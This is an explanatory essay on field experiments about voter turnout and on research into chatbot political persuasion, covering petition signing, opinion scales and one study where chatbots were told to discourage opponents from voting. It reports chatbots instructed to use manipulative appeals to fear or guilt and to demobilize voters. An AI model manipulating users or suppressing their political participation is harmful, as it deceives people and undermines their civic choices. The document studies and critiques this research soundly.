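Most experiments can't detect an effect as small as a quarter of a percentage point, but text messages are cheap enough to test on millions of people. During the 2018 US midterm elections, researchers and Vote.org, a non-profit that encourages people to register and vote, ran an experiment with about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states. The results, published in *Political Behavior* in 2026, showed that texts raised turnout by 0.25 points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. That is 2,500 extra votes for every million people assigned to get a text.

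VoteAmerica's evaluation of its own campaign, *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs*, reports an average increase of 0.26 percentage points for in-person voting, at about $86 per extra vote. The average rises to 0.42 points when the evaluators exclude people whose phone numbers were doubtful matches and people who got messages only about early voting.

Excluding doubtful phone matches is more convincing than excluding a type of message because it failed. If the quality of each match was known before assignment, excluding the doubtful ones gives a more accurate estimate of what a text does when it reaches the right person. But excluding a failed type of message raises the average effect of the rest, even if those messages work no better than they first appeared to.

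The early-voting messages got people to vote earlier without increasing how many voted. Someone who checked the records before election day might have mistaken this for mobilization. Similarly, if a conversation led people to postpone voting, researchers could mistake the delay for demobilization, so they need to wait for the final records.

Results varied between experiments even in such a large programme. The estimated effect of Vote.org's standard message was 0.10 points in one test, 0.24 in another and 0.50 in Texas and Florida. Texts had no detectable effect on people with a predicted turnout score between 70 and 80, except in hurricane-hit areas, where a later analysis suggested a rise of about half a point. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between places and audiences, but some could come from chance and the choice of subgroups.

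### When trust rises but turnout doesn't

In *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, Cao and Athey (2024) measured opinions and turnout in the same experiment. In the two weeks before the 2022 midterm elections, they emailed a random sample of registered voters and recruited about 14,000 for an online survey. Half read that officials from both parties oversee elections, so neither party can control the outcome alone. Before reading this, that half answered a quiz question on the subject for a chance to win a $20 gift card, which gave them a reason to pay attention. The control group read general information about the elections.

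The message increased the share of people who fully trusted the results by about five percentage points, but turnout was 58.5% in the treatment group and 60.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences such as past voting, Cao and Athey estimated that the message reduced turnout by 1.4 points, an effect they would have missed if they had measured only trust.

Nearly all of the fall was among Republicans, especially those who saw Democrats as less of a threat. In that group, turnout was 59.5% with the message and 66.1% without it. The message also increased the share of moderate Republicans who expected their party to win and didn't vote. Cao and Athey suggest that greater trust made these voters more confident of victory, and that they were also less worried about the other side. In the calculus of voting, more confidence would lower p, the chance of casting a decisive vote, and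 less worry would lower B, the benefit of winning.

The explanation is plausible, but the estimate is uncertain. Without adjustment, the overall fall was just short of statistical significance. With about 6,800 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 2.3 points, so it was too small to detect a fall of 1.4 points reliably. When a small experiment produces a significant result, it is likely to overestimate the effect, because a smaller estimate wouldn't have been significant. The much larger estimate for moderate Republicans is based on only 1,532 people.

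Another problem was that about 12% of the treatment group didn't finish the survey, compared with less than 1% of the control group. This makes the trust result less certain, although it held up in a check that allowed for extreme differences between those who left and those who stayed. The turnout figures seem less affected by dropout. They cover almost equal numbers of people in the two groups, which suggests that Cao and Athey included people who had abandoned the survey in the turnout analysis.

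Dropping them could have hidden the fall. Suppose a message has no effect and turnout is 60% in both groups, but 12% of the treatment group leave, and only 40% of those who leave vote. Turnout among the rest of the treatment group would be 62.7%, which looks like a rise of nearly three points. Official records let researchers avoid this problem, because people who quit a survey or a chatbot conversation still have voting records.

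A larger experiment in Texas tested similar messages outside a survey. During the 2024 presidential election, Thad Kousser and colleagues studied about 148,000 Houston-area voters whom a machine-learning model had identified as conservatives likely to distrust election administration. They assigned about half to receive messages about how officials protect Texas elections, starting in late September. The messages came as online videos, texts, postcards, and television and display advertisements. The researchers measured turnout for everyone and, a month after the messages began, surveyed about 6,400 people on their trust in elections.

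According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, the campaign didn't increase turnout or general confidence in elections, though it may have slightly increased trust in voting by mail. Similar messages had produced large gains in survey experiments. In *Can official messaging on trust in elections break through partisan polarization*, for example, researchers showed people real videos from state and local election officials after the 2022 midterms.

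The difference could have several causes. People in a survey experiment watch a video as part of the survey and usually answer questions straight afterwards. In Texas, people could ignore the advertisements, forget them or see competing claims, and the campaign had chosen a sceptical audience. If a message raises trust by five points among people who pay attention, but only one in ten do, the average rise is half a point. With about 3,200 people per group, the Texas survey would usually have missed a change that small.

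The turnout result doesn't rule out the effect that Cao and Athey reported either. With about 74,000 people in each group, the Texas experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.7 percentage points. If only a fifth of recipients read the message carefully, and it lowered turnout among them by 1.4 points, the average fall would be less than 0.3 points.

### Effects on people who never got the message

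People talk about politics at home, so a message can affect someone who never received it, which researchers call spillover. Nickerson measured this in his recycling experiment by visiting households with two registered voters and checking whether the person who hadn't answered the door voted. In both of his field experiments, about 60% of the effect on the person who answered the door passed to the other voter.

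Spillover can hide an effect when researchers assign people individually. Suppose a conversation lowers one person's chance of voting by five points, and 60% of the effect passes to a housemate in the control group, whose chance falls by three. The experiment would show a difference of only two points, although the conversation reduced the household's expected votes by 0.08. Nickerson studied encouragement to vote, so it is uncertain whether discouragement spreads as easily.

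Assigning whole households to the same group avoids this problem. If researchers speak to one person in each household, they can also estimate the spillover by comparing turnout among the other household members in the two groups. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (Hirvonen, Lassander and colleagues, 2024) used records on household members in Finland to study whether text reminders to young voters also affected the people they lived with.

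Spillover can also occur between households. In Michigan, Gerber and colleagues randomized within clusters of 18 nearby households, which meant many people in the control group lived close to someone who got a letter. If talking to neighbours about the letters encouraged people in the control group to vote, the true effects were larger than the estimates. Assigning whole neighbourhoods would reduce this problem, but the experiment would need many more people because there would be fewer independent units to compare.

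### Reaching the other side's supporters

Unlike the nonpartisan New Haven canvassers, a party wants to change who votes. *Parties are No Civic Charities* (Foos and John, 2016) studied visits and leaflets from the Conservative Party in North East Somerset, an English constituency, during the 2014 European and local elections. The constituency's Conservative MP, Jacob Rees-Mogg, agreed to host the experiment, and party workers delivered the messages.

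The campaign didn't raise overall turnout, but Conservative supporters made up a larger share of those who voted. Supporters of rival parties, particularly Labour, responded significantly less to contact than Conservative supporters did. Leaflets changed the mix of voters as much as visits did.

This is good evidence that the same contact can affect the two sides differently, but a difference between them doesn't by itself show that Labour turnout fell. Suppose 40% of the people contacted are Conservatives and their turnout rises by three points, while nobody else's changes. Overall turnout then rises by only 1.2 points, which could easily go undetected in a modest experiment. If everyone else's turnout instead fell by two points, overall turnout wouldn't change. Both patterns would help the Conservatives, but only the second involves demobilization.

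To tell them apart, researchers have to compare rival supporters who got the message with rival supporters who didn't. Even the difference between the message's effects on the two sides is hard to measure precisely. If an audience is evenly split, detecting a one-point difference takes four times as many people as detecting a one-point average effect. At 50% turnout, it takes about 157,000 people in each of the treatment and control groups.

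A smaller experiment can leave the effect on one party's supporters very uncertain. In New Haven, the canvassing group included only 261 registered Republicans. A visit raised their turnout by an estimated 4.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 25.

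## What do studies of AI persuasion measure, and what do they leave out?

Researchers who study AI persuasion usually ask people for an opinion just after a conversation with a chatbot, while those who study turnout can look up who voted. Two research teams have also asked people to sign a petition, and one used real petitions. In that team's study, the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

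### Experiments that record opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which a chatbot argued for one of 707 positions. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points. In one experiment, the researchers asked again a month later, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

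An agreement scale combines the direction of an opinion with its strength. If a conversation moves someone from 90 to 60 on a policy they support, the study would record 30 points of persuasion, even though the person still agrees with the policy. They may have decided that the other side has some good arguments, or they may have stopped caring. Either change could make them less likely to write to their MP or vote on the issue, and the scale can't show which one happened.

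*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with campaign videos. In the first experiment, 5,198 people talked to a chatbot about college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watched a teacher speak on the same subject, or watched an unrelated video. They answered three questions on a five-point scale immediately afterwards, and 3,412 of them answered again five weeks later. The chatbot and the teacher moved opinions by similar amounts, 0.36 and 0.35 points at first and about 0.2 points after five weeks. The second experiment covered three issues and used real campaign advertisements, but participants answered only one question, immediately after the conversation or video.

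Newer models did better on the same kind of measure. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people, who answered one five-point question about immigration or the minimum wage. On immigration, conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison group watched an unrelated video or, because of a technical fault, saw a blank page.

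To express these results as percentages, both teams counted supporters of a position as 1 and everyone else as 0. An opponent who becomes indifferent therefore stays at 0, and a supporter who becomes indifferent gets the same score as one who changes sides. They also reported results on the full scale, but a middle answer there could come from someone who sees merit on both sides or from someone who has lost interest.

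All these questions were about policies. People can change their minds about college tuition without changing which party they vote for or whether they vote. The next section describes experiments about candidates in real elections, which come closer to measuring voting.

### A petition that matches the person's opinion

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a measure of action in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They used human participants because a test with simulated users can't show whether manipulation changes a real person's mind.

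In the experiments on public policy, the chatbot argued for or against a proposal, such as ending federal funding for public broadcasters. The control group read one-sided information cards instead. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after, then said whether they would sign a petition anonymously. They could also give part or all of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a civic organisation. The researchers had invented the organisations and told participants so at the end.

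More people agreed to sign after talking to the chatbot than after reading the cards. In the policy experiments, donations did not differ significantly. Telling the chatbot to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, raised the share of its replies that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no significant difference to signing.

The petition result doesn't separate participation from preference. Each person's petition matched their final opinion, and Akbulut and colleagues reported the odds of signing a petition that agreed with the chatbot's goal. Those odds can rise because more people agree with the chatbot, even if people on both sides become less willing to sign. The invented figures below show how this could happen with 1,000 people in each group.

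| Group | Agree with the chatbot's goal | Disagree | Share of each side who sign | Sign for the goal | Sign against it | All signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information cards | 400 | 600 | 30% | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Chatbot | 600 | 400 | 25% | 150 | 100 | 250 |

The measure would show a rise from 120 signatures to 150, even though 50 fewer people signed a petition overall. Nothing suggests that this happened in the real experiments. To rule it out, researchers would need to either count all signatures or offer everyone the same petition, whatever their final opinion.

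The information cards are also a poor baseline for detecting demobilization. Like the chatbot conversations, they contained arguments for one side, so if both discouraged equal numbers of people from taking part in politics, the comparison would show no effect.

One result from these experiments suggests that opinions and actions can diverge. On public policy, participants in India were more likely to sign and donate than those elsewhere, although fewer of them became more convinced of their initial view. But people in different countries may also differ in how readily they agree to a researcher's request.

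### Real petitions and a neutral conversation

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults who gave 17,950 responses. They randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions to discuss, on subjects including nuclear weapons, facial recognition, child poverty and pig welfare.

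Most participants talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to sign the petition without revealing this aim. The control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Everyone could then sign the petition by entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation and clicking a button. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step.

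In the 2025 experiment, the persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave an average of eight pence more from their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the organisation keep the money they had raised instead of switching it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In a tedious task that earned money for the organisation, they clicked 2.3 more times, but that difference was no longer significant without the data from the child poverty petition.

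In the 2026 experiment, signing rose by 19.7 points, and participants were 6.1 points more likely to direct a small donation to the organisation. This experiment tested strategies designed to make people act, but those strategies explain only part of the larger effect. Instructing the models to present facts about the issue raised signing by about 12 points in 2025 and 16 in 2026. Newer models and a partly different set of petitions may account for some of that increase.

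The table compares the measures in all five studies. For Akbulut and colleagues, it covers only the policy experiments.

| Study | Question about opinion | Comparison group | Timing | Measure of participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Agreement with political statements, 0–100 | No persuasive conversation | Straight after; also a month later in one experiment | None reported |
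| Chen, Kalla and colleagues | Agreement with policies, five-point scale | Unrelated video | Straight after; also five weeks later in one experiment | None reported |
| Chen, Kalla and Le | Agreement with one policy, five-point scale | Unrelated video or blank page | Straight after | None reported |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Opinion of one policy, 0–100 | One-sided information cards | Straight after | Willingness to sign a petition and to donate to an invented organisation |
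| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues | Support for the petition and the organisation, seven-point scales | Conversation on a non-political subject | Straight after | Signing a real petition, and donations |

### Do the most convincing conversations produce the most signatures?

If conversations that change opinions more also produce more signatures, researchers could use opinion change to identify which models and techniques are most likely to affect behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing different versions of the conversation. The 2025 experiment had 15 versions, combining five models with three kinds of instructions. The 2026 experiment had eight, one for each persuasion strategy.

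The researchers estimated each condition's effect on support for the petition and on signing it. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in 2025 and 0.18 in 2026, and neither was statistically significant.

These correlations measure whether the conditions with larger effects on opinions also had larger effects on signing. They don't show that a person's change of opinion is unrelated to whether that person signs, because within each condition, the people who became more supportive could still have been the ones who signed.

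Even for that purpose, so few conditions give very imprecise estimates, which rule out a very close link but not a moderate one. By a standard method, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 with 15 conditions and from about −0.60 to 0.79 with eight. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment with 15 conditions would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time, and one with eight conditions about a quarter of the time.

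Random error also pulls the correlations towards zero. In 2025 each condition had about 430 people, so if about half of them signed, chance would typically shift a condition's signing rate by 2.4 percentage points. In 2026 the eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. These effects differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.002), but the same test implies that chance accounted for about 31% of the variation among them. A wider range of conditions, including some that barely affected signing, would better test whether opinions predict behaviour.

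Participants' reports of how much they learned provide stronger evidence that opinions and signing respond to different things. In 2025, conditions in which people reported learning more also had larger effects on support for the petition, with a correlation of 0.87 (95% interval about 0.65 to 0.96). The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15 (about −0.6 to 0.4), and the two intervals don't overlap. The 2026 correlations, from an analysis the researchers had planned in advance, were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16. However, learning and support were both self-reported, so people who enjoyed a conversation may have given higher answers to both questions.

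Telling a chatbot to present facts about the issue helped it change opinions but did not help it get signatures. In 2025, this instruction raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two increased signing by almost the same amount, about 12 and 13 points respectively. In 2026, presenting facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The best strategy for getting signatures was letting the chatbot choose among all the techniques, followed by helping people make a specific plan to act.

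Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that adding more facts didn't produce more signatures than other approaches, but even the least effective strategy raised signing by 16.2 points. Their conclusion that information changes attitudes but not behaviour is too strong, because the results don't show that facts had no effect on signing.

Facts aren't always the best way to change opinions either. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. But when Chen, Kalla and Le gave newer models the same instructions, some became slightly more persuasive, while GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

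### Supporters who act without changing their minds

In the petition experiments, opinions changed mainly among participants who hadn't already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. The researchers counted people as supporters if they scored above 5 out of 7 before the conversation.

This could partly explain the weak correlation. A chatbot that is good at winning over doubters may not be good at getting supporters to fill in a form. Someone who already strongly favours a petition may report the same view before and after a conversation, but sign only because of the conversation.

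The researchers found that a ceiling effect didn't explain this pattern, but the comparison of supporters and non-supporters was exploratory.

### Would discouragement work as well?

In the petition experiments, every persuasive conversation encouraged people to sign. The results show that a short conversation can increase participation, but not that one can reduce it by a similar amount.

One reason to expect a difference is that petition signing has less room to fall than voting does. If 15% of people would sign a petition after a neutral conversation, a chatbot could lower that share by at most 15 points but raise it by up to 85. In a national election, a majority often votes, so more people could be discouraged from taking part.

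The techniques may not work in reverse either. Planning when and how to act helps people do things they might otherwise put off, but staying at home takes no planning. But this could also make people easier to discourage, since someone who loses interest only has to do nothing.

Social pressure may also have affected the results. A chatbot asked participants to sign, and the survey then gave them the chance, so some may have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Having to give a real name and email address should have deterred many of them. A chatbot that discouraged voting would instead be working against social pressure.

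Participants could sign the petition within minutes of the conversation, but someone who talks to a chatbot in September may not vote until November. By then, friends, campaigns and news coverage may have renewed their interest. A petition experiment can't show how much of the effect would last. A one-month follow-up on opinions doesn't show this either, because opinions and signing responded differently even on the same day.

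### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

Researchers paid the participants in these studies to talk to a chatbot. A campaign would have to find voters willing to talk to one, so effects measured among paid participants may be a poor guide to effects in an election. Some evidence suggests that people don't find these conversations a chore. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues required only two turns for full payment, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. These participants had chosen to take part in paid research, though, and the researchers doubted whether many other people would voluntarily keep up demanding political discussions.

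Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. In one test, they offered a dollar for a conversation with a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote the chatbot at least two messages.

Low uptake makes the average effect on an audience very small. If a conversation changed the opinions of 5% of the people who had it, about what the researchers found a few weeks after their first experiment, the average effect among everyone who saw the advertisement would be 0.04 percentage points. For a conversation that raised petition signing by 19.7 points, the average effect would be about 0.17 points, or 1,700 more signatures per million people reached. Both estimates assume that people who respond to an advertisement are as easy to influence as Prolific participants.

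The researchers also estimated the cost of each persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

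The estimate that chatbots are cheaper than video ads depends on two very different assumptions. The researchers assumed that in a real campaign a chatbot would be as effective as in their survey, while a video would keep only 1% of its effect, the lowest guess from the 12 experts they asked. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of video advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. Videos would be cheaper than all three chatbot methods if they kept just over 2% of their effect.

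The cost estimates also treat opinions as votes. Chen, Kalla and colleagues calculated that reaching 130 million American adults with the paid advertisement could produce 57,000 "votes". But their experiments measured support for a policy, and the estimate leaves out any effect the conversations might have on turnout.

Differences in reach may matter more than differences in persuasiveness. Tappin (2025) points out in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. For example, a message that keeps one in a thousand people from voting prevents 10,000 votes if it reaches ten million people. A message ten times as discouraging that reaches only 100,000 people prevents 1,000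 votes.

The difficulty of exposing people to AI persuasion mainly limits campaigns that have to recruit an audience. It matters less when people choose to ask a chatbot about politics. If a popular chatbot's ordinary answers made people slightly more cynical or less interested in voting, nobody would need to advertise the conversation. But people who start political conversations are probably more interested in politics than average and may be harder to discourage from voting, so the effect on them could differ from the effect on paid study participants.

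In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), some participants discussed a policy with a chatbot that had no instructions to argue for a side. The study found no detectable effect on their opinions, and its estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. That is reassuring about preferences, but it doesn't show whether such conversations affect people's desire to vote.

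### Designs that hide a fall in participation

To measure an effect on turnout, a study needs a suitable comparison group as well as a question about voting. Suppose researchers assign people to a chatbot arguing for candidate A or one arguing for candidate B, and each conversation discourages some of the other candidate's supporters from voting. The table shows turnout in an invented electorate with equal numbers of supporters for each candidate.

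| Conversation | Turnout among A's supporters | Turnout among B's supporters | Overall turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-political subject | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chatbot argues for A | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Chatbot argues for B | 62% | 70% | 66% |

Each political conversation reduced turnout by four points. Without the non-political conversation as a comparison, researchers would see 66% turnout in both groups and might conclude that the political conversations had no effect.

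Reporting the two sides separately would show that turnout among A's supporters is eight points higher after the conversation that favours A than after the other one. But without the neutral group, researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot favouring A had mobilized these supporters or the other chatbot had discouraged them.

Aldahoul and colleagues' results show how much the choice of comparison can matter, even for opinions. Chatbots instructed to argue for one side moved opinions by more than ten percentage points compared with chatbots without such instructions. That comparison measures the effect of the instructions, so it would miss any effect on turnout that both kinds of chatbot had.

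Even with a neutral group, researchers can miss effects on turnout if they report only the average over both sides. As with campaign advertisements, a rise in turnout among one candidate's supporters can cancel out a fall among the other's.

Studies can also leave out people who hear arguments for their own side. In their second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le had the chatbot argue against each person's existing opinion. This is a good way to study whether people change their minds, and if turnout were measured, it could also show whether hearing the other side discourages people from voting. But nobody heard a chatbot argue for their own side, so the experiment could not detect the kind of mobilization that the petition experiments found among existing supporters.

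Studies can also miss an effect when people leave early. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assigning them to a conversation, and found some evidence that the share differed between conditions. To check their results, they assumed that these people's opinions hadn't changed. That assumption is cautious in a study meant to show that a chatbot changes minds, but in a study of demobilization it could hide the effect, because someone who quits out of disgust with politics would count as unaffected.

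## Has talking to an AI made people less willing to vote?

In the petition experiments, chatbots only encouraged people to act. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, instructed a chatbot to make its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely. The first group's stated likelihood of voting rose by about two and a half points on a scale from 0 to 100, but the second group's didn't fall.

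People still planned to vote after talking to a chatbot that had explicit instructions to demobilize them. This is only limited reassurance, because the experiment had no neutral control and couldn't measure turnout, and it is unclear how much discouragement people actually heard.

### Two goals in one conversation

The experiment ran from August 22 to September 5, 2024, with 2,306 Americans from two online research panels. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump and how likely they were to vote. They also named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages on that subject with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump, and answered the same questions again. The researchers had told participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI.

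The chatbot's first goal was to increase support for its candidate. Its second was to raise the participant's chance of voting if they already favoured that candidate, and to lower it if they favoured the opponent. The researchers gave the chatbot each participant's preference and stated likelihood of voting, and told it to be subtle, positive, respectful and fact-based.

| Participants | Goal for voting | Change in stated likelihood | 95% confidence interval |
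|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters, pro-Trump chatbot | Raise it | +2.64 | +1.72 to +3.55 |
| Harris supporters, pro-Harris chatbot | Raise it | +2.37 | +1.66 to +3.09 |
| One candidate's supporters, opposing chatbot | Lower it | +0.41 | −0.41 to +1.24 |
| The other candidate's supporters, opposing chatbot | Lower it | +0.23 | −0.74 to +1.21 |

The last two rows leave out the candidates' names because the article's supplement is inconsistent about them. Its text reports 0.41 for Harris supporters and 0.23 for Trump supporters, but the differences it reports between the two chatbots fit better if those two figures are swapped. Both figures are close to zero, so the conclusion is the same either way.

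These estimates are fairly precise. Taken at face value, they make an average fall of more than about three-quarters of a point unlikely for either group. By the rough conversion from the 2008 surveys that Rogers and Aida studied, a fall of that size would reduce turnout by about a quarter of a percentage point among the people who had the conversation.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the article, wrote that the chatbots were better at persuading opponents than at mobilizing supporters. That holds for candidate preference, where opponents had more room to move. But supporters of the chatbot's candidate became more likely to say they would vote, while opponents barely changed on that measure. A campaign using such a chatbot would therefore have gained from both groups.

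### What a neutral conversation might have shown

The figures in the table are changes from before the conversation to after it. Everyone in the US presidential experiment talked to a chatbot that favoured one of the candidates, so there was no control group to compare them with, and some of the change could have happened without any persuasion. Answering questions about an election might make people keener to vote, as survey interviews sometimes do, or people might answer a little differently the second time.

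Suppose willingness to vote rose by 2.5 points among people who supported the side the chatbot argued for and by 0.3 points among people who opposed it. The table shows what the chatbots' real effects would be if people who talked about a non-political subject had also changed their answers.

| Assumed change after a neutral conversation | Effect on own supporters | Effect on opponents |
|---|---|---|
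| −1 | +3.5 | +1.3 |
| 0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| +1 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| +2 | +0.5 | −1.7 |

The gap between the two effects is 2.2 points in every row, and random assignment establishes a gap of about this size in people's stated likelihood of voting. Trump supporters ended 2.21 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking to the pro-Harris one (95% interval 0.91 to 3.50), and for Harris supporters the equivalent gap was 2.13 points (1.11 to 3.15). The experiment can't establish how much of the gap was mobilization and how much was demobilization.

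There is a hint of demobilization among the people most certain to vote. At least half of each candidate's supporters started at 100, the top of the scale. In an unplanned analysis of these people, Trump supporters ended 0.80 points higher after the pro-Trump chatbot than after the pro-Harris one, and the gap for Harris supporters was 0.53 points. Since their answers couldn't rise, they must have fallen further after the opposing chatbot. Without a neutral group, it's unclear whether that chatbot discouraged a few committed voters or the one supporting their candidate kept a few answers from slipping.

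The effect is small in any case, but the ceiling at 100 may hide some loss of enthusiasm.

Participants also said what they would do if the election were held that day, with not voting as one of the options. Lin and colleagues reported the changes for Harris and Trump, which give a rough estimate of the change in the share choosing neither candidate. After the pro-Harris conversation, Harris gained 2.1 percentage points and Trump lost about 0.8, so the share choosing neither fell by about 1.3 points. After the pro-Trump conversation, Trump gained 1.4 points and Harris lost about 0.9, so that share fell by about half a point.

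This counts against a large rise in abstention. But "neither" includes third-party voters as well as people who wouldn't vote, and the calculation combines both candidates' supporters. If a few opponents were discouraged from voting, a larger number of undecided people making up their minds could hide it. The researchers presumably know what share of each candidate's supporters chose not to vote, which would be more useful here than the figures they emphasised.

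### How much discouragement did people hear?

An instruction to discourage voting affects people only if it changes what the chatbot writes to them. The political scientists Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu refereed the article before writing their commentary on it. In the reviews that *Nature* published under the manuscript's title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, they pointed out that the instruction may have given opponents a mixed message. The pro-Trump chatbot, for example, had to promote Trump to Harris supporters while discouraging them from voting.

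Persuading people to switch candidates and discouraging them from voting can work against each other. Turning a Harris supporter into a Trump supporter gains Trump a vote only if that person votes. A chatbot that convinces someone that the election matters for the economy or healthcare also gives them a reason to vote, whichever candidate they prefer. The near-zero average could therefore combine some discouragement with some encouragement.

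Another possibility is that the chatbot rarely discouraged anyone from voting. Lin and colleagues classified its messages by 27 persuasion strategies, including storytelling, politeness, criticism of the other candidate and explicit calls to vote for or against someone. The list doesn't include giving people reasons to stay home, so the analysis doesn't show how often the chatbot did that. It is awkward to discourage someone from voting while remaining positive and respectful. The researchers also left the models' guardrails in place, which may have softened the messages further.

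Reading the conversations would settle this, but the researchers haven't made them public because other people could use them to train more persuasive models. They will consider requests for access. Publishing only the number of conversations with opponents that contained any argument against voting wouldn't carry the same risk. Without that number, the result is ambiguous. If most opponents heard such arguments, the result is good evidence that people resist them, but if few did, it mainly shows that this particular instruction didn't work.

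The participants may also have been hard to discourage. Even after talking to the opposing chatbot, Trump supporters put their chance of voting at about 85 on average and Harris supporters at about 88. Occasional voters are probably easier to discourage, and a sample in which at least half are certain to vote has fewer of them. The conversation was also short, and the models date from 2024.

About 6% of the people who completed the first set of questions didn't finish the study. Lin and colleagues found no sign that this share differed between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots. But each chatbot talked to supporters of both candidates, so this comparison wouldn't show whether people quit more often when the chatbot opposed their candidate. Anyone who quit is missing from the results, and the platform saved only complete conversations.

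The researchers also did not check who voted. To avoid influencing the election, they explained the study to participants beforehand, so voting records could no longer show the effect of the conversation alone.

### Canada and Poland

Lin and colleagues ran two more experiments before national elections in 2025. In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland, 2,118 people talked to one that favoured Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, two candidates for president.

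The researchers revised the instructions for these experiments. They say the US experiment combined persuading opponents with demotivating them, and suggest that the resulting mixed messages may be one reason preferences moved less there. In the US, the two chatbots' effects on candidate preference differed by 2.9 points out of 100, compared with about 10 points in both Canada and Poland. Other possible reasons are that Americans already knew a lot about Trump and that the US has a two-party system.

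The Canadian and Polish experiments therefore don't test deliberate demobilization again. They can still show whether people respond differently to a chatbot that argues for their candidate than to one that argues against that candidate. Some participants talked to a chatbot with the standard instructions, and others to one with a restriction, such as avoiding facts. The table shows how much higher people's stated likelihood of voting was after talking to their own candidate's chatbot than after talking to the opponent's. The figures for the restricted versions are sums of estimates in the supplement.

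| Supporters of | Standard instructions | No facts or evidence | No personalization | No advice on how to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carney | +0.5 | +0.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Poilievre | +1.6 | +0.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trzaskowski | +4.4 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Nawrocki | −2.0 | −0.1 | +2.4 | +3.8 |

Under the standard instructions, only the result for Trzaskowski's supporters was statistically significant, with a 95% interval from a rise of 1.0 points to a rise of 7.8. The same conversation appears to have had the opposite effect on Nawrocki's supporters, although that interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 2.0. When the researchers removed their advice on how to persuade, both effects changed direction, though the chatbot still changed people's preferences by about as much.

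Chance probably explains why the advice appeared to mobilize one candidate's supporters and discourage the other's, since each cell of the Polish table is based on only a few hundred people and there is no obvious reason for such a difference. Averaged over the four versions, the effect is about 0.7 points for Trzaskowski's supporters and 1.0 for Nawrocki's.

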